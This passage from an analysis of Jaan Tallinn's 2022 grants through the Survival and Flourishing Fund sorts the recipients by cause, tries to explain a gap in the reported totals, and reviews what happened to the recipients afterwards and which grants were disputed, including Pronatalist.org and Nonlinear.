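Five organisations received 35% of the money, and the top ten received half.

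| Recipient | 2022 total | What it did at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment Research Center | $2.179M | Theoretical research on aligning AI with human interests, plus a new team testing AI models for dangerous abilities |
| Redwood Research | $1.274M | Experiments on making language models avoid a chosen kind of bad output, and on how the models work inside |
| Topos Institute | $1.050M (two grants) | Applied category theory, a branch of mathematics about how systems fit together |
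| Lightcone Infrastructure | $1.000M | Ran LessWrong and offices in Berkeley for people working on AI risk |
| Alpenglow Group | $908,000 | Advised the British government on extreme risks, as the Centre for Long-Term Resilience |

The Alignment Research Center had at least one other large donor besides Tallinn. Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Center* records a two-year grant of $1.25M from Open Philanthropy in November 2022.

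These grants often went through a charity other than the organisation they were meant for, so the place to look for them is the receiving charity's accounts. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on clear thinking, was due to receive $1.615M, but only $450,000 of that was for CFAR itself. The rest was for Lightcone, for a programme of rationality meetups, and for the independent researcher Elizabeth Van Nostrand. Alpenglow's money went through the Centre for Effective Altruism, and the grant for AI Impacts, which studies how AI is likely to develop, went through the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

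### What the money was for

SFF describes all 60 grants as general support, so they can only be sorted by recipient. The table below puts each grant entirely in one group, based on the recipient's main work in 2022. Organisations that cover several kinds of catastrophe, including AI, count under catastrophes. Organisations that mainly support other people's work count as community, even if most of those people work on AI. "Other" covers everything else, including recipients whose work is unclear. The table gives the amount after each name, in thousands of dollars, so that readers who disagree with a grouping can move the grant.

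| Group | Sum | Share | Recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety | $5.472M | 30% | Alignment Research Center 2,179; Redwood Research 1,274; Language Model Safety Fund 582; Fund for Alignment Research 524; Alignment in Complex Systems 425; Technical Alignment Impossibility Proofs 170; BERI-CHAI 168; BERI-ALL 150 |
| AI governance and strategy | $0.975M | 5% | AI Impacts 546; SaferAI 214; The Future Society 84; Modeling Cooperation 83; AIES 2022 conference 38; Oxford China Policy Lab 10 |
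| Biosecurity and other catastrophes | $2.803M | 15% | Alpenglow 908; 1Day Sooner 500; ALLFED 427; ALTER 400; Simon Institute 381; Legal Priorities Project 115; Existential Risk Observatory 44; Global Catastrophic Risk Institute 15; RADVAC 13 |
| Forecasting and reasoning | $1.471M | 8% | Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute 461; Social Science Prediction Platform 346; Manifold Markets 343; Constructive Dialogue Institute 196; Goodly Institute 75; Society Library 50 |
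| Community | $2.808M | 15% | Lightcone 1,000; Nonlinear 599; CFAR 450; CEEALAR 224; Longview 150; Rethink Priorities 150; Rationality Meetups 140; Generation Pledge 70; Elizabeth Van Nostrand 25 |
| Other | $4.693M | 26% | Topos 1,050; Pronatalist.org 482; Center for Election Science 437; Convergent Research 389; Whylome 345; University of Wisconsin–Madison 309; Charter Cities Institute 261; Median Group 250; Laboratory for Social Minds 244; PARPA 200; Consequence Foundries 168; Earth Law Center 100; Scholarship Workshop 100; Foresight Institute 80; Good Science Project 70; Unite America Institute 68; Sentience Institute 50; AddisCoder 30; Maine School of Science and Mathematics 30; Cave Exploration Society 20; MISE Foundation 10 |

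Under this sorting, AI accounts for 35% of the money, less than you would expect from Tallinn's reputation. But the figure depends heavily on a few large grants.

| Change to the sorting | AI share |
|---|---|
| Count AI Impacts as forecasting | 32% |
| No change | 35% |
| Add Lightcone and Nonlinear | 44% |
| Also add Topos | 50% |
| Also add Alpenglow and ALTER | 57% |

The grants to Lightcone and Nonlinear have the strongest case for being reclassified under AI. Lightcone ran LessWrong, a main meeting place for AI safety researchers, and Nonlinear existed to start and support AI safety projects. Topos belongs under AI only if one expects category theory to help make AI safe. AI was one subject among several for Alpenglow and for ALTER, an Israeli group concerned with long-term risks, so counting their whole grants as AI would overstate AI's share. A fair estimate is that between a third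 and a half of the money went to AI.

Four recipients are hard to categorize from SFF's entries: Whylome, Consequence Foundries, the Scholarship Workshop and the University of Wisconsin–Madison, for which SFF does not name a department. Together they received $922,000, so they could add at most five percentage points.

The "other" group is as large as it is because the Survival and Flourishing Fund lets its evaluators support work outside Tallinn's stated priorities, and in the S-process one keen evaluator can be enough to get such work funded. As a result, a round held for Tallinn, who is worried about AI, also included voting reform, charter cities and cave exploration.

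### The missing $4.8M

The $18.2M in SFF's table is about $4.8M less than the $23M Tallinn reported. Some of the difference was surely his giving outside SFF, but all of it may not be, because the two numbers measure different things.

SFF's table leaves out the $970,000 in early grants to 11 organisations missing from the first round's list. If Tallinn counted those grants, the gap shrinks to about $3.8M.

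The table also lists recommendations, some of which may never have become payments. Any that fell through would make the gap larger.

Then there is the calendar. Tallinn's part of the late-2021 round was $8.86M, and he may have paid some of it in 2022. Some of the $9.5M from the second 2022 round may likewise have gone out in 2023. The extremes are far apart:

- If Tallinn paid the whole late-2021 round in 2022 and both 2022 rounds on time, SFF's recommendations come to $27.1M, more than his reported total.
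- If he paid none of the late-2021 round in 2022 and all of the second 2022 round in 2023, they come to $8.7M, leaving $14.3M from elsewhere.

Some evidence suggests that grants moved between years. *Jaan Tallinn's 2021 philanthropy overview* lists a total of $1.9M for four organisations that re-grant money, including the Long-Term Future Fund and the EA Infrastructure Fund. But SFF's 2021 rounds recommended $2.79M from him to those two funds alone. At least $0.9M of that was therefore missing from his 2021 total, most likely because he paid it in 2022.

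SFF's yearly totals also suggest that some grants were paid late. Longterm Wiki, an online database of organisations and grants, saved a copy of SFF's homepage in February 2026. The saved page lists $20M for 2021, $16M for 2022 and $33M for 2023, while the rounds in SFF's table add up to $19.4M, $18.2M and $31.2M. The yearly figures differ, but the three-year sums are almost the same, at $69M and $68.8M. This would fit if SFF dated the homepage figures by payment and about $2M of the 2022 grants were paid after 2022. The homepage figures are rounded, so the close match is partly luck. Subtracting $16M from Tallinn's $22.9M would leave about $7M outside SFF's rounds.

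In his post on 2024, however, Tallinn gave a figure for early 2025 that excluded "2024 grants that were slow to disburse". This suggests that by then he was counting late payments in the year of the grant round. If he did the same for 2022, delays would explain little of the gap, and most of it would be giving outside SFF.

These clues best fit Tallinn having given roughly $4M to $7M outside the rounds. That would not be unusual for him, since the same subtraction for 2021 leaves $3.6M. He described his 2020 grants as "mostly via SFF's grant rounds", and that was probably still true in 2022.

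Without an itemised list of grants and their payment dates, readers cannot tell who received the remaining millions, or whether they include the project that Tallinn left out of his 2021 total. They could remove the 60 grants above and the 11 early ones from such a list and see what remains. The place to look for one is the philanthropy page on his website, which he updates each year.

### Did the money reach endpoints?

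Tallinn exceeded his pledge by $3.0M, so it matters whether more than that went to organisations that pass money on. Among the 60 grants, the clearest case is Longview, which received $150,000. A generous count could also include Nonlinear, the Language Model Safety Fund, PARPA, Convergent Research (which sets up new research organisations) and the two grants to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), which supports university research groups. The total would still be only $2.24M, and several of these organisations did work of their own.

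The late-2021 grants are a bigger problem. That round's recommendations included $2.12M from Tallinn to the Long-Term Future Fund and the EA Infrastructure Fund. If he paid all of it in 2022 and counted it toward that year, the suspicious reader's total rises to $4.36M, which is more than the margin.

The pledge would fail, though, only if most of the doubtful cases went against Tallinn. Money that the two funds passed on to researchers during 2022 reached an endpoint that year, so excluding all of the funds' money would be too strict. He probably met the pledge on this stricter test too, but SFF's records alone are not enough to prove it.

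### What became of the recipients

Of the 59 organisations on the 2022 lists, 28, which had received 68% of the 2022 money, appear again in SFF's table between 2023 and 2026. SFF recommended further grants to ten of the 14 AI organisations, but to only five of the 21 under "other" (Topos, the Center for Election Science, the Charter Cities Institute, the Foresight Institute and the Earth Law Center).

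A repeat grant shows that a later panel still liked an organisation, but not that the first grant achieved something. The lack of a repeat grant shows even less, because the organisation may have closed, found other donors or not applied.

The Alignment Research Center has the best-documented later history. Its evaluations team received $3.247M in the first round of 2023, the largest grant of that round. The team then became an independent organisation, now called Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), which tests what advanced AI models can do on their own. SFF recommended $204,000 for METR in 2024, $120,000 in 2025 and $775,000 in 2026, plus matching pledges of up to $1.85M across 2025 and 2026. The Alignment Research Center itself received $197,000 in 2024.

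METR is probably the clearest success connected with the 2022 grants. How much Tallinn's $2.179M contributed is uncertain, because it was general support for the whole centre, which Open Philanthropy also funded.

Alpenglow now appears under its public name, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. Tallinn backed it in both 2021 rounds, and SFF has recommended money for it every year since 2023. In the second 2023 round, most of the money came from the Future of Life Institute, which gave $769,000, while Tallinn gave $60,000. He gave $1.083M in 2024, $527,000 in 2025 and $429,000 in 2026, not counting matching pledges. The centre survived and kept its main backer's confidence, but grant records cannot show whether it changed British policy.

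Funding for some of the smaller grantees later grew. The Oxford China Policy Lab, which studies China and AI policy, was recommended for $10,000 in 2022. In 2026 it was due to receive $149,000 from Tallinn and $1.246M from Moskovitz. The Fund for Alignment Research, now FAR AI, went from $524,000 to two grants worth $3.09M in the next round. According to Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI*, Open Philanthropy was also supporting its research on misalignment in language models, led by Ethan Perez. Redwood received another $1.098M in early 2023 but has not appeared among the recipients since.

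### Disputed grants

The Earth Law Center, which campaigns for nature to have legal rights, received the only grant that a Recommender publicly disendorsed. The Recommender objected during the round, but SFF published neither their name nor their reason. A later panel nonetheless recommended another $24,000 for the center in 2023.

Pronatalist.org attracted far more criticism, nearly all of it later. Malcolm and Simone Collins founded the group to campaign for higher birth rates. It received $482,000 in the second round, $50,000 of it in advance. No Recommender publicly objected. By April 2023 it was lobbying governments and looking for partnerships with fertility clinics.

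The Conversation's *Pronatalism is the latest Silicon Valley trend* (2024) presented the movement as disturbing and highlighted the Collinses' data-driven approach to genetic selection. Later that year, Hope not Hate, a British group that investigates the far right, described the couple as the movement's de facto spokespeople. Its investigation also covered the German party Alternative für Deutschland, whose slogan called for larger families instead of mass immigration. The Collinses have said in online debate that they appreciate immigration but that rich countries should not use it as a crutch.

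The criticism most relevant to Tallinn is about publicity. In *Keeping up with the Collinses*, Karpf argued that news organisations took the couple seriously partly because a technology billionaire had given them nearly half a million dollars. This is plausible, since journalists did mention the donation. If he is right, the grant brought the couple more attention than its size would suggest. Karpf also called pronatalism a respectable-looking route into eugenics and the Great Replacement conspiracy theory.

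These critics all wrote after the grant, so the panel cannot have ignored them, but it could have foreseen that a campaign about who should have more children would be divisive. SFF has not recommended money for Pronatalist.org again. In 2026, however, Tallinn funded a $295,000 grant to the Institute for Family Studies, an American think tank that also works on birth rates.

Nonlinear received $599,000 in the first round. In September 2023 Ben Pace, who worked at Lightcone, published accusations by two former employees that Nonlinear's founders had mistreated them. Nonlinear published a long rebuttal that December, calling many of the claims false or misleading. Both came more than a year after the panel's decision, so they are weak evidence about its judgement unless a panel member already knew of the complaints. Nonlinear does not appear in SFF's later rounds.
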